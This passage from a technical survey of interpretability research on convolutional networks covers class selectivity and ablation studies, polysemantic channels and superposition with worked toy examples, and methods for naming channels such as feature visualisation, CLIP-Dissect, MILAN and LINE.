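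Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared this damage with class selectivity. If a channel's average activation is $\mu_{max}$ for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-max}$ for all other classes together, its selectivity is

$$\frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}}$$

A channel that averages 8 for birds and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. Selectivity is 1 for a channel that responds to only one class and 0 for one that responds equally to all classes.

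Selective units were no more important than others. In a fully connected network trained on digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. This negative relationship came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. This may be because early channels that detect edges serve many classes, which makes them both important and unselective.

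Morcos and colleagues also found that networks forced to memorise randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correct labels, the five that generalised best were more robust to losing channels than the five that generalised worst. The researchers warned that studying highly selective units may be misleading, but noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes, not for features such as wheels.

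Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a single channel can greatly reduce accuracy on some classes while barely changing overall accuracy. One channel in layer 5 of an AlexNet trained to classify places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the channels in the layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

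Some of these losses could be due to chance, because the largest drop among 365 classes will be noticeable even if a channel does nothing special. As a control, the researchers removed random directions instead of channels, by rotating the channels, setting one of the new coordinates to zero and rotating back. Removing a channel did more damage to the worst-affected class than removing a random direction, and very slightly more damage to overall accuracy. More selective channels tended to cause larger losses in their worst-affected class, so the two ablation studies are compatible.

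Removing groups of channels had larger effects. Removing the five channels most important to a class reduced accuracy on that class by 28% on average, and removing the ten most important reduced it by more than 40%. Removing the same number of channels at random changed little. A network thus relies on particular channels for particular classes, although it usually spreads the information for a class over several of them.

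### Training can strengthen or weaken the alignment

Batch normalisation weakened the alignment in three of these studies. Bau and colleagues found fewer concept detectors in an AlexNet with it, Morcos and colleagues found lower class selectivity, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that single channels carried less information about specific classes. Bau and colleagues suggest that normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training, which is plausible, but they did not test it in their paper. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found an even stronger effect in the layer where they applied dropout to whole channels, removing half of them at random in each training step.

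ReLU is present before training starts, but features have to be learned before they can align with its axes. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) followed this process in language models of five sizes. At each of 29 stages, it compared two models trained from different random starts and measured how much better their individual coordinates matched than randomly rotated ones. The difference averaged 0.003 before training, statistically indistinguishable from zero. It increased most after about 30,000 training steps and was still rising at the end. In these models, most of the axes' special status came from training rather than from the architecture alone.

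*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image classifiers with different random starts, designs and training images, using a score that depends on how individual units respond. It gradually changed the networks' axes and found that the original axes matched better than chance. This is further evidence that the axes are not arbitrary, although a match above chance can still be far from complete.

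### Comparisons with the brain

Many comparisons between networks and brains can't show whether single channels are a better unit than other directions, because they use a linear fit. Such a fit can combine the network's units in any way, so it can compensate for a rotation of the axes. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) reports that a linear fit from a trained AlexNet predicted activity in the ventral stream, a visual pathway involved in recognising objects, with a correlation of 0.180, against 0.091 for an untrained one. A high correlation shows that the network contains relevant information, but not that its units resemble neurons.

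Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) point out in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* that several standard methods disregard what individual neurons respond to. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Khosla and colleagues as showing that single units, filters or voxels in brains and networks can have systematically aligned responses. A voxel is a small volume in a brain scan containing many neurons, so alignment with voxels is weaker evidence about single neurons than direct recordings would be.

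*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that artificial networks develop units selective for categories such as faces and food, although these categories have no biological importance for them. This counts against explaining shared axes by the biological importance of such categories. The paper proposes that non-linear activation functions favour some axes because they break rotational symmetry. *Contravariance Theory* instead gives a mathematical argument based on the task. If two networks are small enough for a sufficiently hard task, and adjacent layers in one match those in the other up to a suitable linear transformation, then their individual units must match too. Ordinary image classifiers often have many redundant channels, so it is unclear how closely they meet these conditions.

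### Better than random directions, but not always the best

Comparing a channel with random directions is a weak test. In a layer of 256 channels, a random direction typically gives each channel a weight of about 1/16, so it mixes nearly all of them. A channel that does better than such a mixture may still be no better than a well-chosen direction.

Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, choose directions from the filters themselves. They write each filter as one row of a matrix and apply the singular value decomposition, which finds the input patterns that the matrix amplifies most and the output directions they produce. Suppose a layer has two 1 × 1 filters with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2). The input (1, 1) gives (3, 3), three times as large, while (1, −1) is unchanged. The layer's strongest direction is therefore the sum of its two channels, which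 neither channel would reveal alone. They illustrate the method with examples, but a strongly amplified direction need not correspond to a single recognisable feature.

Researchers also turn to directions because many channels respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that combinations of neurons can often isolate a single feature where individual neurons don't. It also points out that a direction's effect depends on how strongly it is active. In a purely linear network, doubling the activations just doubles their effect, but in a network with ReLU it can also switch on further neurons. For instance, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ gives 0 for an input of 0.8 and 0.6 for an input of 1.6.

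When a ReLU follows a layer, the evidence supports treating the layer's channels as a privileged basis. Channels match named concepts much better than random directions do, and removing a channel harms the classification of particular classes more than removing a random direction does. But training methods can weaken this advantage, and chosen combinations of channels sometimes isolate features better than single channels do. In a linear bottleneck, the architecture gives little reason to start with single channels, so an investigator has to find useful directions another way.

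## Why does one channel respond to several unrelated things?

A single channel in one of the later layers of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) labels it 4e:55 and uses it as its main example of a polysemantic unit.

Images that look different can activate a channel because they share a feature. A channel that responds to dog heads facing left and right still detects one kind of thing. Cats and cars might also share something that people overlook, such as two round shapes side by side, which could be eyes or headlights. Olah and colleagues checked for a shared cause with feature visualisation, which starts from random pixels and keeps changing them to raise the channel's activation. Whatever appears in the finished image is there because it made the channel respond more. For channel 4e:55, the method produced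 a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no visible element common to all three. This is good evidence against a shared cause, although the method favours whatever activates the channel most and could miss a weaker cue.

Mixed channels make a network much harder to analyse. If a channel with five meanings feeds another with five, the weights between them connect 25 pairs of meanings at once, so nobody can examine one pair separately.

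### Four explanations

A feature usually means an attribute that a layer represents. One explanation for a channel responding to several unrelated features is that the features lie along directions other than the channel axes. Shi, Li and colleagues note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that rotating two perpendicular features 45 degrees away from the channel axes makes both channels respond to both features, but rotating back separates the features without loss.

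After ReLU, no activation is negative, so two activation patterns can be perpendicular only if they have no channel in common. Features can still share channels without outnumbering them, however. Suppose a cat activates channels 1 and 2 equally and a car activates only channel 1. Channel 1 responds to both, but channel 2 gives the strength of the cat feature, and channel 1 minus channel 2 gives the strength of the car feature, even when both are in the picture.

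Another explanation is superposition, in which the layer represents more features than it has channels. Some features must then overlap, whichever axes are chosen, and no set of weighted sums of the channels can recover them all. Mistakes occur when overlapping features appear in the same image, so features that share channels are probably ones that rarely appear together.

A channel can also come to respond to unrelated features by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows that random initial weights can assign two features to the same channel, and that training can then strengthen the overlap, even if there are enough channels for every feature to have its own.

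Lastly, the responses may share a cause that people fail to see, as with the layer-5 channel that Zeiler and Fergus traced to grass in the background. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models, where a neuron can seem to respond to several concepts because the inputs contain the same word in different senses. For example, a neuron that responds to the word "bank" would seem to respond to both rivers and money.

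The explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | Number of features | Two features in one image | Effect of adding channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions off the channel axes | no more than the channels | weighted sums separate them | no direct effect |
| Superposition | more than the channels | they interfere | the need to share disappears once there is room |
| Chance | can be fewer than the channels | they can interfere | mixing becomes rarer but can persist |
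| Overlooked common property | one where people see several | no separate features to recover | no direct effect |

More than one of these causes may operate in the same layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) also lists training noise as a possible cause. Dropout, for example, may lead a network to spread each feature redundantly over several channels, so that different features share channels.

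### Six features on four channels

For example, a ReLU layer with four channels can represent six features in superposition. Four channels form six pairs, so each feature can have its own pair. When a feature is present, both of its channels have the value 1. Each channel belongs to three pairs, so it responds to three features.

The next layer can read a feature by adding its two channels, subtracting 1 and applying ReLU:

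$$\text{reading}=\rho(x_a+x_b-1)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the feature's channels. An ordinary filter with a one-pixel window can do this, with weights of 1 for the two channels, weights of 0 for the others and a bias of −1. The table gives the readings for one feature alone and for two combinations.

| Feature | Its channels | A alone | A and F | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
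| B | 1, 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1, 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2, 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With A alone, the activations are 1, 1, 0, 0. The pair for A sums to 2 and gives a reading of 1. Every other pair sums to 1 or less, so ReLU gives a reading of 0. Likewise, any other feature shown alone gives a reading of 1 for its own pair and 0 for the rest, although no single channel identifies any feature.

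When the image contains A and F, all four channels have the value 1 and all six features seem to be present. A better readout wouldn't help, because B with E and C with D produce the same activations as A with F. When the image contains A and B, the activations are 2, 1, 1, 0. The readings for A and B are twice as high as they should be, and C and D seem to be present although neither is in the image.

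How much features that share a channel interfere with each other depends on how often they occur together. If each of six features is present in 1% of images, independently of the others, only about 2.5% of the images with any feature contain more than one. If each is present in 30% of images, the figure is about 66%. Features that are absent from most inputs are called sparse, and they can share a channel with little interference because they rarely occur together.

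Larger layers offer far more combinations. With 20 channels and three channels per feature, there are 1140 possible groups. Two different groups share at most two channels, so subtracting 2 instead of 1 recovers any feature shown alone. If every group represented a feature, each channel would respond to 171 features.

The number of channels limits how many features can be present at once more tightly than it limits how many can exist in total. Shi and colleagues (2026) studied a readout that uses only weighted sums and must be accurate for every combination of up to $k$ features. They report that, under certain conditions, the number of channels must grow almost as fast as the square of $k$, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

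### Superposition in toy models

The example shows that superposition is possible, but somebody chose its weights by hand. *Toy Models of Superposition* tested whether training produces anything similar. The researchers made artificial data in which they knew every feature, and trained a small network to compress the feature values $x$ into fewer numbers and then reconstruct them:

$$x'=\rho(W^\top Wx+b)$$

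The matrix $W$ compresses the values, and each of its columns is the direction assigned to one feature. The transpose $W^\top$ maps the compressed values back to the features, and $b$ contains a bias for each feature. Training reduced the squared reconstruction error, weighted by the importance the researchers gave each feature.

In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two numbers. When the features were usually present, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

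Shi and colleagues explain the change with two features that must share one number. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. If the network stores only one of them and always reads the other as 0, the expected squared error is $p$. If it stores the first minus the second, ReLU recovers either feature when it appears alone, but both readings are wrong when the features appear together, so the expected error is $2p^2$. For $p=0.1$, sharing reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02, and the two strategies have equal error at $p=0.5$. Without ReLU, the best weighted readout of the shared number explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

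*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) analyses a related model with a different error function. In the best solution, important features each have their own dimension, unimportant ones have none, and those in between can share dimensions. Features can share only if their kurtosis, which measures how much of their variation comes from rare, extreme values, is above 3. A feature that is either on or off has a kurtosis of $1/(p(1-p))-3$, where $p$ is the fraction of inputs in which it is on. This is above 3 if the feature is on in less than about 21% of inputs.

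The compressed numbers in the five-feature experiment don't pass through ReLU, unlike the channels of an ordinary convolutional layer. The researchers also trained networks with ReLU in the middle to compute the absolute value of many features. Computing each absolute value separately would take two units per feature, one for each sign, but when the features were sparse, the trained network shared units between features. In some places, one unit produced a false response and another cancelled it. The researchers say it is "very unclear" how far their findings apply to real networks.

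More recent experiments suggest that such sharing depends on the training objective. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, in which a network with 50 ReLU units had to process 100 sparse features. It processed only half of them when trained on the usual squared error, but all of them when trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises one large mistake more than several small ones. In this second case, its outputs were somewhat too small. Each feature used 5 to 7 units and each unit served 10 to 12 features, much like a larger version of the six-on-four example. When the experimenters moved one feature's pattern of activations to the units of another, the strongest output changed to the second feature in every pair they tested.

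### Mixing with room to spare

The chance explanation applies even when there are enough channels for each feature to have its own. Before training, each feature happens to activate some channels slightly more than others, and training amplifies these differences. A penalty on activations, which Lecomte and colleagues include in their model, shrinks all of a feature's weights at the same rate, while training makes large weights grow faster than small ones. The channel with the largest starting weight therefore usually ends up representing the feature alone. If the same channel starts with the largest weight for two features, it may end up representing both.

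With $n$ features and $m$ channels, two given features have the same leading channel with probability $1/m$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of such collisions is $n(n-1)/(2m)$. In this model, a collision lasts only if the two features use the channel with opposite signs, which happens half the time. About $n^2/(4m)$ channels should therefore stay mixed. For 256 features, the formula gives 64 mixed channels in a layer of 256 channels and 4 in a layer of 4096. Experiments with widths in this range agreed with the formula.

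In such a layer, the features never outnumber the channels, so superposition, as the table defines it, isn't necessary at any of these widths. Doubling the width only halves the number of mixed channels. However, the formula doesn't apply directly to InceptionV1. InceptionV1's channels have no negative activations after ReLU, so two features can't share a channel by using opposite signs. The model behind the formula was also trained on inputs that contained only one feature at a time, so a shared channel never caused a mistake, whereas photographs usually contain many features at once.

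### How common are mixed channels?

These studies don't give a reliable percentage of channels in vision networks that respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues, who report spending thousands of hours examining individual neurons, considered the typical neuron, or sometimes another direction in activation space, understandable. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes neurons with one clear meaning as fairly easy to find in vision models but apparently rare in large language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several vision studies that noticed neurons responding to unrelated things. It also cites a 2020 study of a small language model whose neurons responded to an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns.

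The evidence on depth is inconsistent. In the OpenAI catalogue of InceptionV1, channels became harder to describe towards the fifth layer, but in the AlexNet that Bau and colleagues studied, people could describe a larger share of the channels in layer 5 than in layer 2. Both results concern how easily people can describe channels, which doesn't establish how many are mixed, because a channel with one meaning can be hard to put into words and a channel with an agreed description can also respond more weakly to other things.

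Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study of width by Kong and colleagues, who split neurons into several smaller ones without increasing the number of non-zero weights. On simple logical tasks, measures of mixing fell and accuracy rose, especially where many features had shared a neuron. Splitting neurons also made convolutional networks more accurate. Random splits worked almost as well as chosen ones. Mixing should fall with more neurons whether it comes from superposition or chance, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

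Any count of mixed channels also depends on how strong a second response has to be. Suppose a channel has an activation of 10 for dogs and 4 for cars. Its top images all show dogs, so it looks monosemantic if you examine only those. Network Dissection would give a similar impression, because it keeps only the best-scoring concept for each channel. If any response above zero is enough, the same channel is mixed, and so are most channels in most networks.

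*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) uses a loose definition of a polysemantic neuron in its study of GPT-2, a language model. It selects the 30% of neurons that respond most to each class of text and counts any neuron selected for more than one class as polysemantic. For positive and negative film reviews, the selections overlapped by more than 60%. Two random selections of 30% would already share about 30% of their members, and the two kinds of review share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Much of this overlap may therefore come from neurons that respond to one thing found in both classes.

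In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) use a much stricter definition of a polysemantic channel for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. They consider a channel only if, for each of two classes, it accounts for more than 3% of the class score in at least 75% of that class's training images. With 2048 channels, 3% is about 60 times the average share. The channel must also respond to the two classes for different reasons, which they judge from the previous layer. One channel that meets these conditions responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. The rule misses weaker responses and any mixture within a single class. Hesse and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and don't report how many channels pass.

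### Telling the explanations apart

To check whether two responses have a common cause, Hesse and colleagues calculate how much each channel of the previous layer contributes to the response, averaged over the images of each class. This gives one list of contributions per class. If the cosine similarity of the two lists is below 0.5, where 1 means the same proportions, they treat the channel as mixed. Nearly all the pairs of classes below this value were also far apart in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea without class labels, by grouping a channel's strongest activations according to the earlier units that caused them.

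The test provides evidence against the explanation that cats and cars share an overlooked property, because a channel that detects one pattern should usually rely on the same earlier channels each time. The dog-head channel in InceptionV1 is an exception, because it combines separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads. The test can't distinguish between the other three explanations, since in all of them cats and cars would activate the channel through different earlier channels.

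Two successive layers in InceptionV1 give some support to superposition. The first has a channel that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, Olah and colleagues found no equally pure car channel, because the network spreads the information over several channels that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so an inability to tell them apart can't explain the mixing. It also seldom needs to recognise a dog and a car in the same place, which makes them suitable for sharing channels.

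This pattern doesn't fit the simplest version of the chance explanation, in which each feature ends up on one channel. It would fit features that don't align with individual channels but don't outnumber them either, or redundancy caused by training noise. Distinguishing superposition from these explanations would require knowing how many features the layer represents, and Olah and colleagues did not count them.

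Another test looks for the errors that overlapping features should cause. An adversarial attack changes an image slightly to make a classifier fail. It could exploit the overlap by activating many features a little at once. Shi and colleagues report that Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested this in small models where they controlled the number of features. When the layer was wide enough for every feature, the learned directions became perpendicular and none of 1000 attacks succeeded. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, successful attacks followed the overlaps between classes more closely as the researchers narrowed a layer. This links narrow layers to overlapping directions, but the features in the test were the output classes, not the features that inner channels respond to.

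Reading out more features than a layer has channels would be the most direct evidence for superposition. A 2023 study of language models came close to this with individual examples. Adding three mixed neurons identified one compound word almost perfectly, much as adding two channels identifies a feature in the six-on-four example. But the researchers did not try to show that the features outnumbered the neurons. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a trained network comes from rotated features, training noise or a shortage of dimensions.

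## How are channels given names, and how far can the names be trusted?

Unlike positions, channels need a legend, like the key to the colours on a map, and researchers have to compile it by experiment.

Most of these experiments start by reducing the map of channel $k$ to one number $a_k(I)$ for each image $I$, often the map's average over all positions. The researcher then looks for what the images with high values of $a_k$ have in common.

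### Photographs that activate the channel most

The simplest label for a channel is a set of photographs. The researcher computes $a_k$ for every image in a large collection, sorts the images from highest to lowest value and looks at the first few, much as Zeiler and Fergus did with nine per channel. The images are of the kind the network normally processes, and the method needs no list of candidate concepts.

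The image collection limits what the top-ranked images can show about a channel. Some image always ranks first, so a channel that detects sailing boats will look like a detector of something else if the collection has no boats. If every boat in the collection is at sea, the ranking can't show whether the channel responds to the boat or the water.

The top nine images are also a tiny sample, just 0.018% of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. The inputs that caused lower activations were often very different from the top ones, which did not reliably predict them. A name based on the top images can therefore fit the channel's rare, extreme activations but misdescribe the activations that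 account for most of its influence on the network.

### Images synthesised for one channel

Feature visualisation doesn't need a collection. It treats the pixels as unknowns and searches for the image

$$I^*=\arg\max_I\,a_k(I)$$

Starting from random pixels, the program repeatedly computes the derivative of $a_k$ with respect to every pixel and moves the pixels slightly in the direction that raises $a_k$:

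$$I\leftarrow I+\eta\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial I}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. This procedure is called gradient ascent. Since $a_k$ averages over all positions, the search gains by repeating a pattern across the whole image.

Unrestricted gradient ascent tends to produce noisy patterns that activate the channel but nobody can recognise. Researchers therefore shift and rotate the image at random during the search, or add penalties that favour natural-looking or varied results. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the standard account of the method, shows such pictures for all the channels of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). The restrictions make the pictures easier to interpret, but part of what the viewer sees then comes from the researcher's choices rather than the channel.

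### Can people predict a channel from its images?

If a set of images explains a channel, someone who has studied them should be able to predict how the channel responds to a new photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw reference images for one channel, either synthetic or photographic, and then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel more strongly. To make the task as easy as possible, the researchers took one photograph from those that activated the channel most strongly and the other from those that activated it least.

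In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic references. In a second experiment with 23 participants, people who knew convolutional networks did no better than lay people. Accuracy fell to 65% with one synthetic reference and 73% with one photograph. Synthetic images are therefore informative, but less so than the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline.

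Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to test whether larger networks have clearer units. This seemed plausible because a network with more channels has less need to make features share them. They compared nine models, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people, recruited online, gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of these passed the quality checks.

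With photographs as references, all nine models scored about 80%. Neither more parameters nor more training images helped, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest model in the comparison. These scores don't show that larger networks mix features as much as small ones do. A larger network may also learn more features, and a task built on extreme activations can't measure what a unit mixes in at lower activations.

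The researchers then gave people a harder version of the task for two of the models, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP. They kept the same references but took the new photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and was close to chance with synthetic images. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people understood well in the easy task were not reliably understandable in the harder ones.

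A unit might respond to one thing at its highest activations and to another at lower ones. One could then object that the harder task is unfair, but the top images would also be a poor guide to the unit as a whole. Zimmermann and colleagues answer the objection by pointing out that the activations form a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This isn't conclusive, since photographs of quite different things can have similar activations.

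Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimate that covering the roughly seven thousand units of GoogLeNet with human tests would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 dollars. Their paper *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) therefore introduced an automatic measure, the Machine Interpretability Score. According to the accompanying web page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score correlates strongly with the human results and ranks the nine models in the same order. The team also confirmed its predictions in a new experiment with people. The score makes it possible to compare whole networks, but it estimates how well people would do at the task, not what a channel responds to. Most of the human results behind it come from the easy version of the task, so a high score is weak evidence about a channel's lower activations.

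### Visualisations that have nothing to do with photographs

Feature visualisations can be misleading, which is a more basic weakness than their lower scores. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualisations are unrelated to what their units do with photographs.

One of their constructions starts with two output units of InceptionV1, one for feathers with activation $F$ and one for donuts with activation $D$. The researchers add a small classifier that gives $E=1$ for a photograph and $E=0$ for a synthetic image. This is easy to learn, because an image in the course of gradient ascent never looks like a photograph. With a large constant $K$, they then build a new unit $A$:

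$$B=\rho(D-KE),\qquad C=\rho\big(F-K(1-E)\big),\qquad A=\rho(B+C)$$

For a photograph, $E=1$ reduces $B$ to zero, and $A$ responds to feathers. During feature visualisation, $E=0$ reduces $C$ to zero, and the search moves towards an image of a donut. Someone who relied on the visualisation would call $A$ a donut detector, although it does not respond to any photograph of a donut.

With this circuit on every output unit, the researchers could shuffle the visualisations of the whole layer or make them show arbitrary pictures, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second construction, which needs no classifier, adds to each unit a term that is zero for natural images but nonzero at the much higher activations that visualisations reach. In one layer of ResNet-50, all 512 units then had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy didn't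 change.

Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary InceptionV1, since most networks have not been tampered with. They visualised its output units, whose meanings are known, and passed the resulting images back through the network. If a visualisation of "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured the similarity of the activations by rank correlation, rescaled so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity stayed near 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

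The test weakens inferences from the pictures but doesn't show that they are useless, and it covers only one visualisation method and only output units. The cat faces and car fronts in the visualisation of channel 4e:55 do activate that channel, but photographs of cats and cars may activate it through a different path in the network.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that no visualisation based on maximal activation can be reliable for networks in general, because a function's maximum reveals little about the rest of the function. For example, two units might take inputs $p$ and $q$ between 0 and 1, with one computing $0.9p+0.1q$ and the other $0.1p+0.9q$. Both have their maximum, 1, at $p=q=1$ and their minimum, 0, at $p=q=0$, so their visualisations are identical. But when $p=1$ and $q=0$, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second 0.1, so nobody could tell from the visualisations whether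 a unit responds strongly or weakly to this input.

The theorem concerns guarantees, and a method without one can still be right most of the time. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to find hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always looking at photographs as well. They add that photographs are not a complete safeguard, because other researchers have shown that altering a network can change its top photographs too.

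### Choosing a word by similarity

When channels are studied through photographs and visualisations, a person has to name them. Network Dissection automated the naming with hand-labelled images, so the names could only come from a fixed list of concepts. Newer methods use models that have learned to connect images and language.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) names channels using CLIP's vectors for images and texts. The user supplies a set of images, which need no labels, and a list of words. CLIP-Dissect computes a table of how well each word $t_m$ fits each image $I_i$, as the dot product of their vectors. It then runs the same images through the network and records channel $k$'s activation $a_k(I_i)$ on each one. It names the channel with the word whose column in the table best matches these activations.

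The result depends heavily on how the method measures the match. Cosine similarity did poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the channel. A better rule considers only the set $B_k$ of the most strongly activating images and scores each word by

$$\log p(t_m\mid B_k)-\lambda\log p(t_m)$$

The first term raises the score of words that fit the top images, and the second lowers the score of words that fit almost any image. Suppose there are two top images and $\lambda=1$. For each of them, CLIP gives "picture" a probability of 0.4 and "dog" 0.3, so the products over the two images are 0.16 and 0.09. Over all the images, "picture" has a probability of 0.4 and "dog" only 0.01. With natural logarithms, "picture" scores $\log(0.16/0.4)=-0.9$ and "dog" scores $\log(0.09/0.01)=2.2$, so the channel gets the name "dog". The version that worked best replaces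 the sharp boundary of $B_k$ with a gradual one.

CLIP-Dissect took four minutes to name all the units in five layers of ResNet-50. In a check of 500 random neurons, its names were a good match for 65.5% on average. Oikarinen and Weng also tested it on the output units, whose correct names are the ImageNet classes. They scored how close each name was in meaning to the correct one, with 1 being identical.

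| Images supplied | Words supplied | Closeness to the correct name |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3000 common English words | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | 20,000 common English words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet | the ImageNet class names | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 common English words | 0.37 |

The network is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from what the user supplied. CLIP-Dissect always returns a word from the user's list, so if the right word is missing, it returns the nearest substitute without warning. The right list is known in advance for output units, but nobody can check whether a list contains the right word for a channel in the middle of the network.

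### Writing a description

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a captioning model that describes a unit in a phrase instead of choosing a label from a list. To create its training data, people described the 15 images that most activated each of many units in several known networks, with everything masked except the regions where the unit was active. *DeViL* (2023), which reuses this collection, reports that it contains more than 50,000 descriptions. MILAN was trained to predict these descriptions and can then caption the top images of units that no person has looked at.

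A phrase can express more than a single word, but MILAN learned its phrases from people who saw only top images, and its phrases likewise describe only those images. For one AlexNet unit, a person wrote "green animals and plants" and MILAN wrote "Grass". Oikarinen and Weng found that MILAN's descriptions were sometimes very accurate but often too general or wrong. They judged the descriptions themselves while comparing MILAN with their own method, so their finding is not independent.

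### A model that runs its own experiments

Unlike CLIP-Dissect and MILAN, which work from a fixed set of images, MAIA (the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent) can test its guesses. It is a language model that also accepts images and has tools that, according to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), let it look at strongly activating images, generate new images and edit existing ones. The agent writes short programs that call the tools and measure the unit's activation, and it revises its hypothesis after each result. *AnyBottle* (2026) prints the instructions for one version, which must give its final description after 25 rounds.

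Suppose a channel's top images show dogs on grass. The agent can generate one image of a dog on a sofa and another of an empty lawn, or replace the dog in a photograph with a sheep, and compare the activations. If the lawn alone activates the channel, "dog" is the wrong name. Ranking photographs couldn't show whether the channel responds to dogs or to grass if the two always appeared together.

The results of these experiments depend on how well the image generator works. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) used a similar editing test and found that the editing model sometimes failed to remove the object or damaged the rest of the picture. When the activation didn't change as expected, they couldn't always tell whether the name was wrong or the edit had failed.

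The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA but can reuse the results of earlier experiments in later ones. It also has a tool that describes the regions where a unit is active.

LINE is simpler than MAIA. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. A small language model takes the names and their scores and proposes a new name. An image generator then draws five pictures of it, and the name's score is the unit's average activation on these pictures. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general name, and LINE picks the name with the highest score. For one unit, the list began with names such as "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search arrived at "weightlifting".

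For 25% of the units, the winning name came from the language model rather than from the ImageNet classes. But the search can fail when no name on the starting list is close to the right one, as happened with a unit that responds to graduation clothes. The generator may also be unable to draw concepts from specialised fields such as medical imaging.

### One name for several meanings

LINE favours whichever concept raises a channel's activation most. If a channel responds strongly to wheels and somewhat less to faces, the search moves towards wheels and may never test faces. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge this limit and report that using several names from the final list improves the descriptions. CLIP-Dissect also gives each channel a single word.

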